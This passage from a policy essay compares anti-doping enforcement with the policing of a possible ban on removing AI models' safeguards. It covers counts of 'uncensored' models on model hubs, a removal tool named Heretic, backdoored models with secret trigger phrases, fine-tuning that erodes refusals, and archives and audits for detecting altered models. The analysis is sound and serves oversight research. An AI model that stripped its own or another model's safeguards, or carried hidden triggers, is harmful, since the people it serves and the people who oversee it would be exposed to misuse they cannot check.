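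An earlier investigation had missed a chance to make Schmidt's work harder. An Austrian court had convicted a sports manager of blood doping, but Austrian law at the time did not allow the authorities to confiscate his machines. They returned the machines on condition that he give them to a charity. Instead, he sold them to Schmidt for €50,000, and they made up most of Schmidt's equipment. The Munich court confiscated Schmidt's computer and phone.

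### The Moscow laboratory

The Moscow laboratory's tests often detected doping, but the laboratory concealed the results. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport* describes a Russian state-supported scheme that hid hundreds of positive tests. The Russian government denies wrongdoing. The laboratory recorded its samples and results in a database called LIMS, and a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the 2015 version.

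WADA retrieved more data and samples from the laboratory in 2019. Somebody had altered or deleted parts of the data, but WADA's forensic specialists recovered a large amount, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*. The whistleblower's copy gave investigators a version the laboratory could not change.

By April 2026 the investigation had produced 302 sanctions against 291 athletes in 22 sports, as reported in The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). Weightlifting accounted for 107 cases and athletics for 93. For comparison, WADA's *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* show that 0.77% of 256,769 samples were positive in 2022, which is about

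0.0077 × 256,769 ≈ 1,980 positive results.

One set of records therefore led to sanctions equal in number to about 15% of a year's positive tests worldwide, although some positive tests do not lead to sanctions because the athlete had medical permission. The cases also took a long time. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the last 12 in athletics went back more than a decade. A court confirmed sanctions against four Russian rowers only in November 2026, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*.

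To get the data, WADA had to reinstate Russia's anti-doping agency, which it did in 2018 under strict conditions and despite fierce opposition from critics. WADA's president told reporters that it could never have obtained the critical evidence otherwise (Dawn, 2026). He was defending his organisation's decision, but investigators could not have searched a Moscow laboratory without Russian cooperation.

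### Storing samples for later tests

Anti-doping organisations can also keep a sample until a better test exists. The Code allows them to bring a case up to ten years after a violation. The limit was eight years in Armstrong's time, but USADA argued that it did not apply to him because he had fraudulently concealed his doping.

When testers collect urine, the athlete divides it between two bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests the A sample and freezes what is left. If a new method later finds a drug in the sample, the athlete can ask the laboratory to check the result by testing the B bottle.

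The International Olympic Committee retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Summer Games once scientists had found ways to detect traces of some steroids much longer after use. Retesting exposed 73 violations from London 2012, for which athletes lost 31 medals, and dozens more from Beijing 2008. Many of the offenders at both Games were weightlifters. Officials chose many of the samples because they considered the athlete or sport high-risk, so the share that tested positive does not show how common doping was.

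Storage can deter an athlete even when no current test works, because the athlete cannot know what laboratories will be able to detect in ten years or take the sample back. Suppose today's test has a 5% chance of catching a particular drug, and there is a 30% chance that a laboratory will retest the sample within ten years with a method that finds it. The athlete's total risk is then

1 − (0.95 × 0.70) ≈ 34%.

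A delayed penalty deters athletes less than an immediate one, particularly if they expect to retire soon. It matters more to potential Olympic champions, who could lose a medal years after winning it.

Athletes may not know what laboratories can already detect. Before the 2002 Winter Olympics, scientists secretly developed a test for darbepoetin, a long-acting form of EPO, and it caught three prominent cross-country skiers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that early tests for such drugs may be one reason the drugs never became widespread, although they also stay in the body longer, which makes them easier to detect.

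The same review cites a possible deterrent effect from testing for EPO-type drugs. Athletes' first samples accounted for 43% of the positive results, and the positive rate fell as testers took more samples. But this pattern would also appear if testing removed the careless users early and the others learned to avoid detection.

### What makes people report

Many people knew about the US Postal team's doping, which USADA says went on for more than a decade. Some spoke early, and USADA says Armstrong retaliated against several riders, a former team doctor and Betsy Andreu, a teammate's wife. Potential witnesses who have seen such retaliation need protection from dismissal, lawsuits and harassment. They also need an investigator outside the team who will act on what they report.

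A lighter penalty can persuade people who broke the rules themselves to give evidence. At the time of the Armstrong case, the rules allowed a reduction of up to three quarters for "substantial assistance". The six active riders received six months each, compared with two years for Leogrande. In Operation Aderlass, the former cyclist Danilo Hondo received an eight-year ban, with five and a half years suspended because he cooperated. Austria's anti-doping committee, however, banned Dürr for life in 2019, according to Pilbara News' *German doctor in blood doping ring jailed*. He had also tested positive for EPO at the 2014 Winter Olympics, so his ban was not simply a response to the documentary. Even so, other athletes could easily conclude that speaking out had not helped him.

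Financial rewards can also encourage witnesses to come forward. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and keep part of what the government recovers. Landis used it to sue Armstrong over the Postal Service's sponsorship. Armstrong settled in 2018 for $5 million, of which Landis received $1.1 million. But rewards can also attract false or exaggerated reports, so investigators need to check them against other evidence.

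These incentives work only if somebody other than the offender knows. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 10% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 27% for three people and 88% for twenty. In practice, people influence one another's decisions to talk. Cycling's code of silence discouraged all riders from talking about doping, but after Floyd Landis spoke, the others had less reason to protect the secret.

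A lone offender has no accomplices or other witnesses who could report the offence. He Jiankui had colleagues and patients who could have exposed him, although he made the births of the gene-edited babies public himself. Somebody can remove a small AI model's safeguards at home without involving anyone else.

### Who could report safeguard removal

When someone privately removes safeguards, the people most likely to know are customers, collaborators and members of online forums where that person discussed it. AI whistleblower laws mostly protect the staff of AI companies instead.

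California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks at developers of the largest models. They can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, but only if they learned of the breach through their work.

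These laws could help expose a company that secretly served an altered model after a regulator approved a safer one. They would do little for a forum member who knows that another user has removed a model's safeguards. Neither law offers a reward, and the AI Act does not prohibit safeguard removal in itself. A legislature that banned safeguard removal could protect anyone who reports it in good faith and reduce penalties for participants who come forward before an investigation begins.

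### Which records exist

If nobody reports a removal, investigators may still be able to reconstruct it from records that other companies hold.

| Record | Who has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud logs | The cloud company | Which account rented which machines, and when |
| Upload history | The model hub | The account, the time and the file hash of each version |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and online shops | Who paid for computing time or bought an altered model |
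| Files on a device | The suspect | The original and altered weights, training data and software used |

Each record is weak evidence alone, since thousands of people rent AI chips every day, but several records together can be much stronger. Suppose an anonymous account uploads an altered trillion-parameter model to the hub at 3 p.m., and a cloud customer had that morning rented enough chips to hold the model, then sent the same amount of data to the hub at 3 p.m. Investigators would have good reason to seek a warrant for that customer's computers. A file there with the same hash as the upload would link the customer to the model.

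Companies routinely delete logs. If investigators discover an altered model a year after its publication, the hub may still have the files, but the cloud company may no longer have a record of who rented the machines. A legislature could require companies to keep account and payment records for a fixed period, but not the contents of customers' files. Such a rule would still affect the privacy of many innocent customers, so it would be easier to justify for rentals large enough to run the biggest models than for every account.

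A small model altered and kept at home would leave only the files on the suspect's device.

### An archive of published models

A hub could also store the models themselves, as anti-doping bodies store urine samples. It would keep a restricted copy of every published version, with its file hash, upload time and account details, even if the uploader later deletes the public copy.

A model's weights are easier to preserve than urine. They do not degrade, and investigators can test them any number of times without using them up. If the roughly 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards in July 2026 each took up 16 gigabytes, the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, they would fill

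6,500 × 16 GB = 104,000 GB, or 104 terabytes.

At $1 per terabyte per month, a typical price for rarely read storage, this would cost about $104 a month. An archive would also need to include unlabelled models, and storing a million models of the same size would cost about $16,000 a month.

Later tests could find several things in such an archive:

- **Hidden triggers.** Qi and colleagues' altered model behaved almost normally without its secret phrase. If police found such a phrase on a seized computer, investigators could try it on every archived model.
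- **Undeclared ancestry.** A better provenance test could show that a supposedly new model was an altered copy of a known one.
- **Missed removals.** An improved audit could find altered models that had passed the hub's test when somebody uploaded them.
- **Common authorship.** Similar weight changes in several anonymous uploads could suggest that one person or tool had made them.

The Moscow case is a reason to keep a second copy of the archive with an independent body. The hub could also publish the file hashes on the day of each upload, so anyone could later check whether somebody had replaced a file.

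The archive would contain dangerous models, so it would need strong security. Once section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is in force, the operator of a UK archive who knowingly kept a generator of child sexual abuse images could also commit the possession offence, unless an exemption or defence applied. Lawmakers would have to provide for such archives explicitly.

An archive would deter publishers less than stored urine deters athletes. An athlete gives a sample under their own name and can lose a medal years later, but an anonymous uploader may have nothing to lose unless investigators can identify them. The archive would work best on companies and on hobbyists who publish under a name they value. It would not affect people who never publish their models. If a test exposed an altered model ten years later, the copies already downloaded could not be recalled.

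## Estimating how many violations are missed

Laboratories reported about 1,980 positive doping tests in 2022, but nobody can tell from that figure whether doping was common or rare. The number of people caught depends on two things that can change separately:

people caught = people breaking the rule × share of them detected

If 1,000 people break a rule and the authorities detect 5% of them, they catch 50. If the rule then deters half of the offenders while better tests double the detection rate, the authorities still catch 50, and the ban seems to have achieved nothing.

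The number can also fall when offenders' behavior hasn't changed. CBS News reports that when the Justice Department stopped prosecuting sellers of defeat devices in January 2026, the EPA's head of enforcement told staff that the agency would no longer investigate or pursue criminal cases over tampering with emission control software. Criminal convictions will therefore fall no matter how many truck owners tamper. To judge whether a ban is working, a regulator needs an estimate of violations that doesn't depend on how many people are caught.

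### Asking people anonymously

Athletes who dope have good reason to deny it, even in a survey that promises anonymity. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes a method the statistician Stanley Warner proposed to get around this. The respondent secretly rolls a die, and the result determines whether they respond to "I have used doping substances" or to the opposite statement. The researcher sees only "true" or "not true" and doesn't know which statement the answer refers to.

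A later version, the unrelated question method, replaces the opposite statement with a harmless question, such as whether a relative's birthday is in the first half of the year. Let p be the share of respondents who get the sensitive question, q the share of people who would answer yes to the harmless one, and λ the share who answer yes overall. If π is the share who have doped, then

λ = pπ + (1 − p)q, so π = [λ − (1 − p)q] / p.

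Suppose two thirds of respondents get the doping question, the rest get a harmless question with a 50% yes rate, and 35% answer yes overall. The harmless question accounts for 1/3 × 50% = 16.7 percentage points of the yes answers. The other 18.3 points come from the two thirds who got the doping question, so the estimated yes rate for that question is 18.3 ÷ (2/3) = 27.5%.

Answering yes doesn't expose anyone, since about a third of those who said yes in this example have never doped. However, the estimate is less precise. With 1,000 respondents, its 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with 2.8 if everyone answered a direct question honestly.

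### Doping at two championships in 2011

Rolf Ulrich and colleagues used the unrelated question method at the 2011 World Athletics Championships and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games, and published the results in 2018. The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that, of the 2,167 athletes who took part, an estimated 43.6% at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the official drug tests at the two events, respectively, were positive.

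The gap exists partly because the survey asked about a whole year and every prohibited substance or method, whereas a urine test can detect some drugs for only a few days. Even the athlete biological passport misses some users.

The survey figures may also be too high. A respondent who answers at random says yes half the time. If the harmless question also has a 50% yes rate, a group of such respondents produces an estimate of 50%, whatever their true rate of doping. If the true rate were 10% and a fifth of respondents answered at random, the survey would report

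0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

Both published estimates are fairly close to 50%, so this objection is serious. But random answers alone would not push an estimate above 50%, and the Pan-Arab estimate was higher than that.

Dishonest answers have the opposite effect, because some athletes say no whichever question they get. If 10% of the respondents in the first example did this, the estimate for the other 90% would rise from 27.5% to 33%. To estimate how many respondents always say no, the cheater detection model compares the answers of two groups that have different chances of getting the sensitive question.

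*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reported much lower estimates from a second method, the single sample count, used at the same two events. Each respondent sees the doping question along with several harmless ones and reports only how many they would answer yes to. With four harmless questions that each have a 50% yes rate, the average count would be 2.0 if nobody had doped, so an average of 2.2 implies that 20% had. The method gave estimates of 21.2% for the World Championships and 10.6% for the Pan-Arab Games.

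The second method may have its own bias, because it also estimated that only about 9% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games took vitamin, mineral or herbal supplements, which is implausibly low for elite athletes. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) revisited the disagreement by comparing the two methods' results in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. Nobody has an independent count of the athletes who doped at these events, so the true figures are unknown. But even the lower estimates are about 42 times the positive test rate at the World Championships and three times the rate at the Pan-Arab Games.

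*Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* tests a newer design for these surveys in three UK studies. It cites a meta-analysis that found randomised methods more valid than direct questions on sensitive subjects. Self-reports can still be hard to interpret. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no difference in doping between sports that USADA considers high-risk and others. It suggests that heavier testing may have reduced doping in the high-risk sports, but athletes who face more tests might also be more reluctant to admit doping.

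### How the EPA estimated tampering

For diesel trucks, the EPA worked from sales records. Its officials had collected these from sellers of defeat devices during about five years of civil investigations. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) covers larger pickups whose owners removed or disabled all the emission controls between 2009 and 2019. DieselNet describes it as apparently the first attempt anywhere to quantify tampering with vehicle emission systems. The calculation had four steps:

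1. Officials listed 57 product lines of tuners made for removing emission controls. They counted each sale as one altered truck, because makers usually lock a tuner to one vehicle at a time.
2. They had sales figures from the manufacturers for 18 product lines and from distributors for another 27. These gave 352,109 trucks. For the remaining 12 lines they had no data and added nothing.
3. A distributor's records cover only part of a product's sales. Officials assumed that the share was 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on how many other distributors offered the product, and scaled up the figures. This raised the total to 557,478, or about 15% of the diesel pickups of this size from model year 2003 or later.
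4. For each type of truck they then calculated the additional pollution:

excess NOx = altered trucks × remaining miles × (emissions per mile without controls − emissions per mile with them)

Laboratory tests showed that trucks without controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx as intact ones. Where officials had no test results, they used the certified emissions of older engines built without the controls, which gave a lower figure. The total was about 570,000 tons of excess NOx, or roughly one ton per truck. That total covers the trucks' remaining lives, so most of the excess may not yet have been emitted when the report appeared.

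The scaling in step 3 accounts for 37% of the estimated trucks, and it depends heavily on judgement. A distributor's 1,000 sales become 4,000 if officials assume a 25% share, but only 1,333 if they assume 75%. Some buyers may never have installed their tuner, or may have restored the controls later. But the total leaves out 12 product lines, all other types of vehicle, and trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware. EPA says the figure describes what its investigators found and is not an estimate of tampering nationwide.

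Roadside remote sensing could provide an independent check because it measures exhaust instead of sales. Suppose intact trucks emit 0.2 grams of NOx per mile and stripped ones emit 9, close to the EPA's figures for modern trucks. If 15% have no controls, the average is

0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 9 ≈ 1.5 grams per mile,

more than seven times that of an intact fleet. But worn-out or badly designed controls would also raise the average, so researchers would need to look at how many individual trucks emit at the level of one without any controls, and then inspect some of them.

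Little roadside research since 2020 has addressed the question. *Real-world NOX emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States* (Meyer and Bernard, 2024) uses remote sensing to study emissions in ordinary driving and cites a total of more than 140,000 tons of NOx from over 5 million diesel trucks in 2020. Spread evenly over 15 years, the EPA's 570,000 tons would come to 38,000 tons a year, about a quarter of that total. The EPA's figure is therefore plausible in scale, but this comparison does not confirm the number of altered trucks.

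### Counting altered models on hubs

Anyone can search a model hub, so researchers have counted altered AI models directly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) each examined Hugging Face in detail. The radio station WYSU (2026) and Stokel-Walker reported simpler counts.

| Count | Date | How it identified models | Result |
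|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Links to known models and datasets | 11,598 models |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 repositories |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Keywords, then an AI classifier | 12,360 repositories |
| WYSU | May 2026 | One removal method only | Over 6,000 models |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Labels | Over 6,500 models |

The results differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. A repository is a page on the hub that holds a model's files, and many repositories contain compressed copies of the same altered model. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, 3,471 held original altered models, 8,164 held compressed copies, 547 held blends of several models, and 178 held datasets.

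10a Labs searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and looked through everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. GPT-5 then rejected about 30% of the 17,727 results as irrelevant. No human checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that nobody had altered to remove safeguards. When he tested 20 of the altered models, they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones.

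Lin and colleagues used a method that could find models without safeguards even when they weren't obviously labelled as such. They mapped how 17,104 models and their training datasets derived from one another, then trained software on known examples to infer which other models lacked safeguards. For example, a model fine-tuned on a dataset of harmful answers probably lacks safeguards even if its description doesn't mention this. They then tested 84 of the models they had identified and judged that all 84 lacked safeguards.

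But a model may lack safeguards without anyone having removed them. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are unaltered releases from their developers, Mistral AI and EleutherAI, and these seven had about 73 million downloads, 40% of the total. Fewer than 8% of all the models identified had more than 10,000 downloads.

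Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of users. As Sokhansanj explains, somebody who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it every time, and Hugging Face does not publish the number of separate users. One company can also download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. For some repositories, Hugging Face hides downloads or does not track them.

### The Oxford study of deepfake models

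*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports a similar count of image models fine-tuned to depict real people. These modifications add a person's likeness instead of removing refusals, but they also spread through hubs. On Civitai, a hub for image models, the study found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

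The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 of these were meant to depict real people, 96% of them women. They inferred each model's purpose from its description because, for ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, and only 46 of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "nsfw", meaning sexually explicit, while 4,998 carried the vaguer tag "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some uploaders obscured what their models were for to comply with Civitai's rules. The count also leaves out models that people shared in private groups or kept to themselves.

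### How the biases compare

Each of these methods can miss violations and also count things that are not violations.

| Method | What it counts | Why it may be too low | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised survey | People who admit to breaking the rule | Some deny it, and others refuse to take part | Careless answers, if the true rate is below 50% |
| Sales records | Products sold | Some sellers hide their records or escape investigation | Some buyers never use the product |
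| Count of published models | Files on a hub | It misses private copies and many unlabelled models | It includes duplicates and models that nobody uses for harm |

Of the three methods, only a survey can reach people who alter a model at home without buying or publishing anything. But it needs a large sample if violations are rare. If 1% of the population had removed a model's safeguards, a randomised survey like the one in the worked example would need about 50,000 respondents to measure that share to within half a percentage point. A regulator would do better to survey people who already run models on their own computers, because the share is probably much higher among them.

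Counts of published models are the least informative about harm, because even a model's download count doesn't show whether it contributed to a crime. The programs people build on altered models reveal more about their intentions. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for committing fraud or writing malware. The purpose of the rest was ambiguous.

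A biased measure can still show a trend if its bias stays the same. If a survey always finds half the offenders, a fall in the measured rate from 20% to 10% means that offending has halved. But a ban is likely to change the bias because it gives people a new reason to hide. If publishers responded by deleting labels such as "uncensored" from 60% of the models that carried them, a keyword count would fall by 60% even if all the models stayed online.

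### What to measure before a ban on safeguard removal

A regulator should therefore begin measuring before publishers have a legal reason to disguise their models. The easiest first step is to record daily what is on the hubs. Hugging Face shows downloads only for the past month and for all time, so the figures for a particular week can't be recovered unless someone saved them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) has tracked downloads this way since July 2025, and uses the tag that names a model's parent to find models derived from it. It excludes compressed copies for home computers, which a regulator should include because many people run altered models in that form.

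The regulator also needs a measure that doesn't rely on labels, and could get one by testing a random sample of models. Lin and colleagues considered it impractical to test every model on Hugging Face, which had more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing each takes at least ten minutes, so installing them all on one machine would take more than 13 years. Casper and colleagues list the evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved technical problem. For a sample, the regulator could install 2,000 models in about two weeks on one machine and test whether each refused far fewer harmful requests than the model it was modified from. If 2% did, the hub would have roughly 10,000 to 18,000 such models, labelled or not. Some makers weaken safeguards by accident, so this estimate would not be a count of offenders. A second sample that favoured frequently downloaded models would show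 how common weakened safeguards are among the models people actually use.

A randomised survey should ask separately whether people have altered a model, run one that somebody else altered, or shared one, because these numbers could move in different directions after a ban. For example, fewer people might share altered models while more make their own.

The regulator should also collect evidence of harm, such as how often police find an altered model on the computers of people they arrest for fraud, and how many malicious programs rely on one. It should record how many staff hours it spends on enforcement, so it can tell whether a rise in cases is due to more offending or more searching.

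The baseline should cover at least a year because the supply of altered models can change abruptly. In late 2025 a programmer released Heretic, which the law firm Akerman identifies as the tool used in the Financial Times investigation. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month afterwards. A ban that took effect that October would have appeared to cause a nearly fourfold increase. The regulator could separate the effect of a ban from that of a new tool by tracking the same measures on hubs in countries without a ban.

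## Setting the standard of proof and the penalty

The share of violations that the authorities detect also determines how large a penalty needs to be. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. In the simplest version of this model, a violation pays if

gain > chance of punishment × penalty.

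A penalty therefore deters only if it is larger than the gain divided by the chance of punishment. Suppose a workshop can earn $5,000 from an illegal change and has a 2% chance of punishment. The penalty must then exceed

$5,000 ÷ 0.02 = $250,000.

If more inspections raised the chance to 10%, a penalty just above $50,000 would be enough. Larger penalties may seem cheaper than more inspections, since inspectors need salaries. But Becker aimed to minimise the total loss to society, including the harm from offences and the expense of policing and punishment, so his model does not imply that a government should try to catch everyone.

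### Limits of large penalties

A fine cannot take more than an offender has. If the workshop's owner has only $20,000, the chance of punishment must be above 25% for the expected fine to outweigh a $5,000 gain. Prison can further deter people without money, but it costs the state money while fines raise it, so economists generally recommend using fines first.

Juries may also refuse to convict if the penalty seems out of proportion. Suppose investigators catch 2.5% of offenders and juries convict 80% of those when the penalty is $250,000. The average cost to an offender is

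0.025 × 0.8 × $250,000 = $5,000.

If the legislature doubles the penalty and the conviction rate falls to 30%, the average cost drops to $3,750, so the larger penalty deters less.

People respond to the risk of punishment they believe they face, which may differ from the actual risk. A workshop owner who thinks the chance of punishment is 0.5% would be deterred only by a penalty of more than $1 million. Publicising successful cases could correct this belief, but raising the maximum penalty would not.

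In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance matters more, though he found that no prominent theory of crime explained why. Most statistical studies since then have found that a higher chance of punishment reduces crime and that severity has a weaker effect. Cause and effect are hard to separate in these studies, because a rise in crime can overload the police and lower the chance of punishment. But if the findings are right, a severe penalty is a poor substitute for detection, which is the hardest part of enforcing a ban on a hidden change.

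### How sport makes violations easier to prove

Anti-doping organisations have raised the chance of punishment partly by lowering the burden of proof. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps this approach. That code takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to UK Anti-Doping's *The World Anti-Doping Code*.

The Code's ban on having a prohibited substance in a sample is a strict liability rule, so it applies even to athletes who took the substance unknowingly. For most substances, any quantity breaks the rule.

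The organisation must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel. This standard is higher than the balance of probability, which civil courts use, but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Code compares it to the standard that most countries use for professional misconduct.

After a positive test, the panel presumes that an accredited laboratory handled the sample correctly. To challenge this, the athlete must show that the laboratory probably departed from its rules in a way that could reasonably have caused the result. The organisation must then prove that the departure did not cause the result. The panel may draw an unfavourable conclusion if the athlete refuses to attend the hearing and answer questions.

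Fault still affects the length of the ban. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, a summary from the drafting stage, gives these bans for the substances least likely to have an innocent explanation:

| What the athlete can prove | Ban |
|---|---|
| None of the following | 4 years |
| The use was reckless but not intentional | 3 years |
| The use was neither reckless nor intentional | 2 years |
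| No significant fault or negligence | 0 to 2 years |
| No fault | None |

Athletes usually know better than anyone else what they have taken, so it makes sense to ask them for an explanation. But someone who unknowingly took a contaminated supplement may have thrown away the packet months before learning the test result. An athlete who cannot show how the substance entered their body faces a four-year ban by default, or three years in exceptional cases.

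### The Claudia Pechstein case

The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein did not fail any of the drug tests she took between February 2000 and April 2009. The International Skating Union nevertheless banned her for two years in 2009 because of her blood values. According to Dispute Resolution Germany, this was apparently the first doping ban based on circumstantial evidence alone.

Pechstein appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 2009/A/1912 P. v. International Skating Union (ISU)* (2009) sets out the evidence. Reticulocytes, or young red cells, made up 3.49% of her red cells on the day before a championship in Norway, and 3.54% and 3.38% the next day. Eleven days later the figure was 1.37%. The union considered 0.4% to 2.4% normal. The panel also compared Pechstein with her own record, taking 2.1% as her usual level and allowing for natural variation of up to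 36.1%:

2.1% × 1.361 ≈ 2.86%.

All three values from Norway were above this limit.

The panel did not let the union rely on the presumptions that follow a positive test. The union had to prove that the samples, their transport, the machine that analysed them and the database were reliable, and that the values showed doping. It did not have to prove intent.

The panel then reached its verdict by elimination. It rejected cold, altitude, exercise and infection as explanations, noting that the rink was indoors and only 125 metres above sea level. The experts agreed that an inherited blood disease could explain the values, but a specialist Pechstein had chosen examined her and found no sign of one. An independent expert who had considered a mild disorder a fair possibility changed his mind after seeing the specialist's report. The panel called the report decisive, considered disease "safely excluded",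 and concluded that doping was the only reasonable explanation left.

In 2015, the Sports Integrity Initiative reported that five medical experts consulted by Germany's Olympic confederation had each concluded that the medical evaluation behind Claudia Pechstein's ban was wrong. Nearly ten years later, a Swiss hospital found that Pechstein does have an inherited blood disorder, a mild form of dehydrated hereditary stomatocytosis, according to ISU (2025). In this disorder, red cells break down early, so the bone marrow makes more young ones. She and the ISU announced a settlement in March 2025 without disclosing its terms. She had claimed about €8.4 million, according to bluewin's *Claudia Pechstein ends her illustrious career at the age of 53* (2025).

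The union did not say that the ban was a mistake, and its statement does not address whether a mild disorder could explain a fall from about 3.5% to 1.4% in 11 days. The diagnosis also does not prove that Pechstein never doped. But the panel was wrong to rule out a blood disease, and its verdict depended on ruling one out. A medical examination that finds nothing is strong evidence against a disease only if it would probably have detected that disease, and the experts in 2009 had concentrated on a different disorder, hereditary spherocytosis.

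Rare diseases are also more common among athletes with abnormal results than among athletes in general. Spherocytosis affects about one person in 2,000, so a federation that screens 10,000 athletes can expect about five of them to have it. If the disease gives them unusual blood values, the screening will tend to flag them.

### Did athletes agree to these rules?

Critics object that innocent athletes are punished because guilty ones are hard to catch. If a panel were 80% sure of guilt in each of 100 cases and convicted every time, about 20 of those athletes would be innocent. Panels don't assign a probability to comfortable satisfaction, so the real error rate is unknown. A ban can do serious harm to an innocent athlete. Pechstein's, for example, kept her out of the 2010 Winter Olympics.

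Defenders of the rules reply that athletes accept them as a condition of competing, that a ban does not take away anyone's liberty, and that clean athletes would lose medals under a weaker system. Pechstein had signed a statement accepting the anti-doping rules and the arbitration court's authority. The Swiss government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that she could have used her fame to oppose the arbitration clause. She replied that athletes who refuse such clauses cannot compete.

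Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had agreed to arbitration voluntarily. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2018 that she had not freely given up her right to a public hearing and awarded her €8,000, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Sport arbitration and competition law*. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also found against the 2016 ruling. Its *Constitutional complaint challenging admissibility of arbitration clause successful* (2022) explains that sport may need arbitration to fight doping, but that the law must protect the weaker party when the other can dictate the terms.

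Both courts objected that athletes had no right to a public hearing. They did not require sports bodies to prove intent, or doping beyond reasonable doubt. Consent can therefore help justify a specialised tribunal with a lower standard of proof, but not one that denies athletes basic protections.

### Tests of guilt for safeguard removal

People who alter AI models have not agreed to anything comparable. Some have accepted a developer's licence, but that is a contract with a company. A criminal court can send them to prison, so prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including intent or knowledge for most serious offences. Legislatures do create strict-liability offences, but mainly for regulatory matters such as food safety.

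The choice between strict liability, knowledge and intent to cause harm would determine which of these people committed an offence:

| Person | Strict liability | Knowledge | Intent to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model on medical notes and unknowingly weakens its safeguards | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Removes the safeguards because refusals are annoying, and publishes the model | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
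| Removes the safeguards to get help with an attack | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Strict liability is the easiest standard to enforce, because a prosecutor would only have to prove who altered the model and that its safeguards no longer worked. But Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can erode safeguards, so the rule would also criminalize people who only meant to improve a model for a task such as note-taking. Strict liability would be fairer for orders that carry no punishment. A regulator could require a publisher to withdraw or repair a model whose refusal rate had fallen below a set level, whatever the reason.

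Requiring proof of intent to cause harm protects careless and curious people, but it would miss most publishers. Someone who uploads an altered model for thousands of strangers may not care what those strangers do with it, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove more than that. The test better suits the most serious offence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* similarly reserves its higher penalty for intent. Section 77, which was not yet in force in the July text, sets a maximum of ten years for running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse, compared with five years for making an image generator.

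The best standard for penalizing someone who publishes an altered model is probably whether they did so knowingly. Prosecutors could prove knowledge from a description such as "uncensored", the use of a removal tool, or the publisher's own tests before and after the change. Some publishers would avoid testing so they could deny knowing. A legislature could address this by also covering people who should have known, as US law does for sellers of defeat devices, but only if there were a cheap official test that an ordinary hobbyist could run.

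A defendant may say that the loss of safeguards was accidental. The court should not reject this claim merely because it cannot think of another innocent explanation, which was the weakness of the Pechstein verdict. It can often check the claim by having the training repeated, whereas nobody could repeat the weeks before Pechstein's blood tests. If the defendant hands over the training data and settings, an expert can fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model and see whether its refusal rate falls by a similar amount. The expert should do this several times, because the results will vary a little between runs.

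Becker's formula suggests that criminal penalties should concentrate on publishing. Suppose someone values a model that never refuses at $50 and has a one in 10,000 chance of punishment for altering it at home. Deterring them would take a penalty above

$50 ÷ 0.0001 = $500,000,

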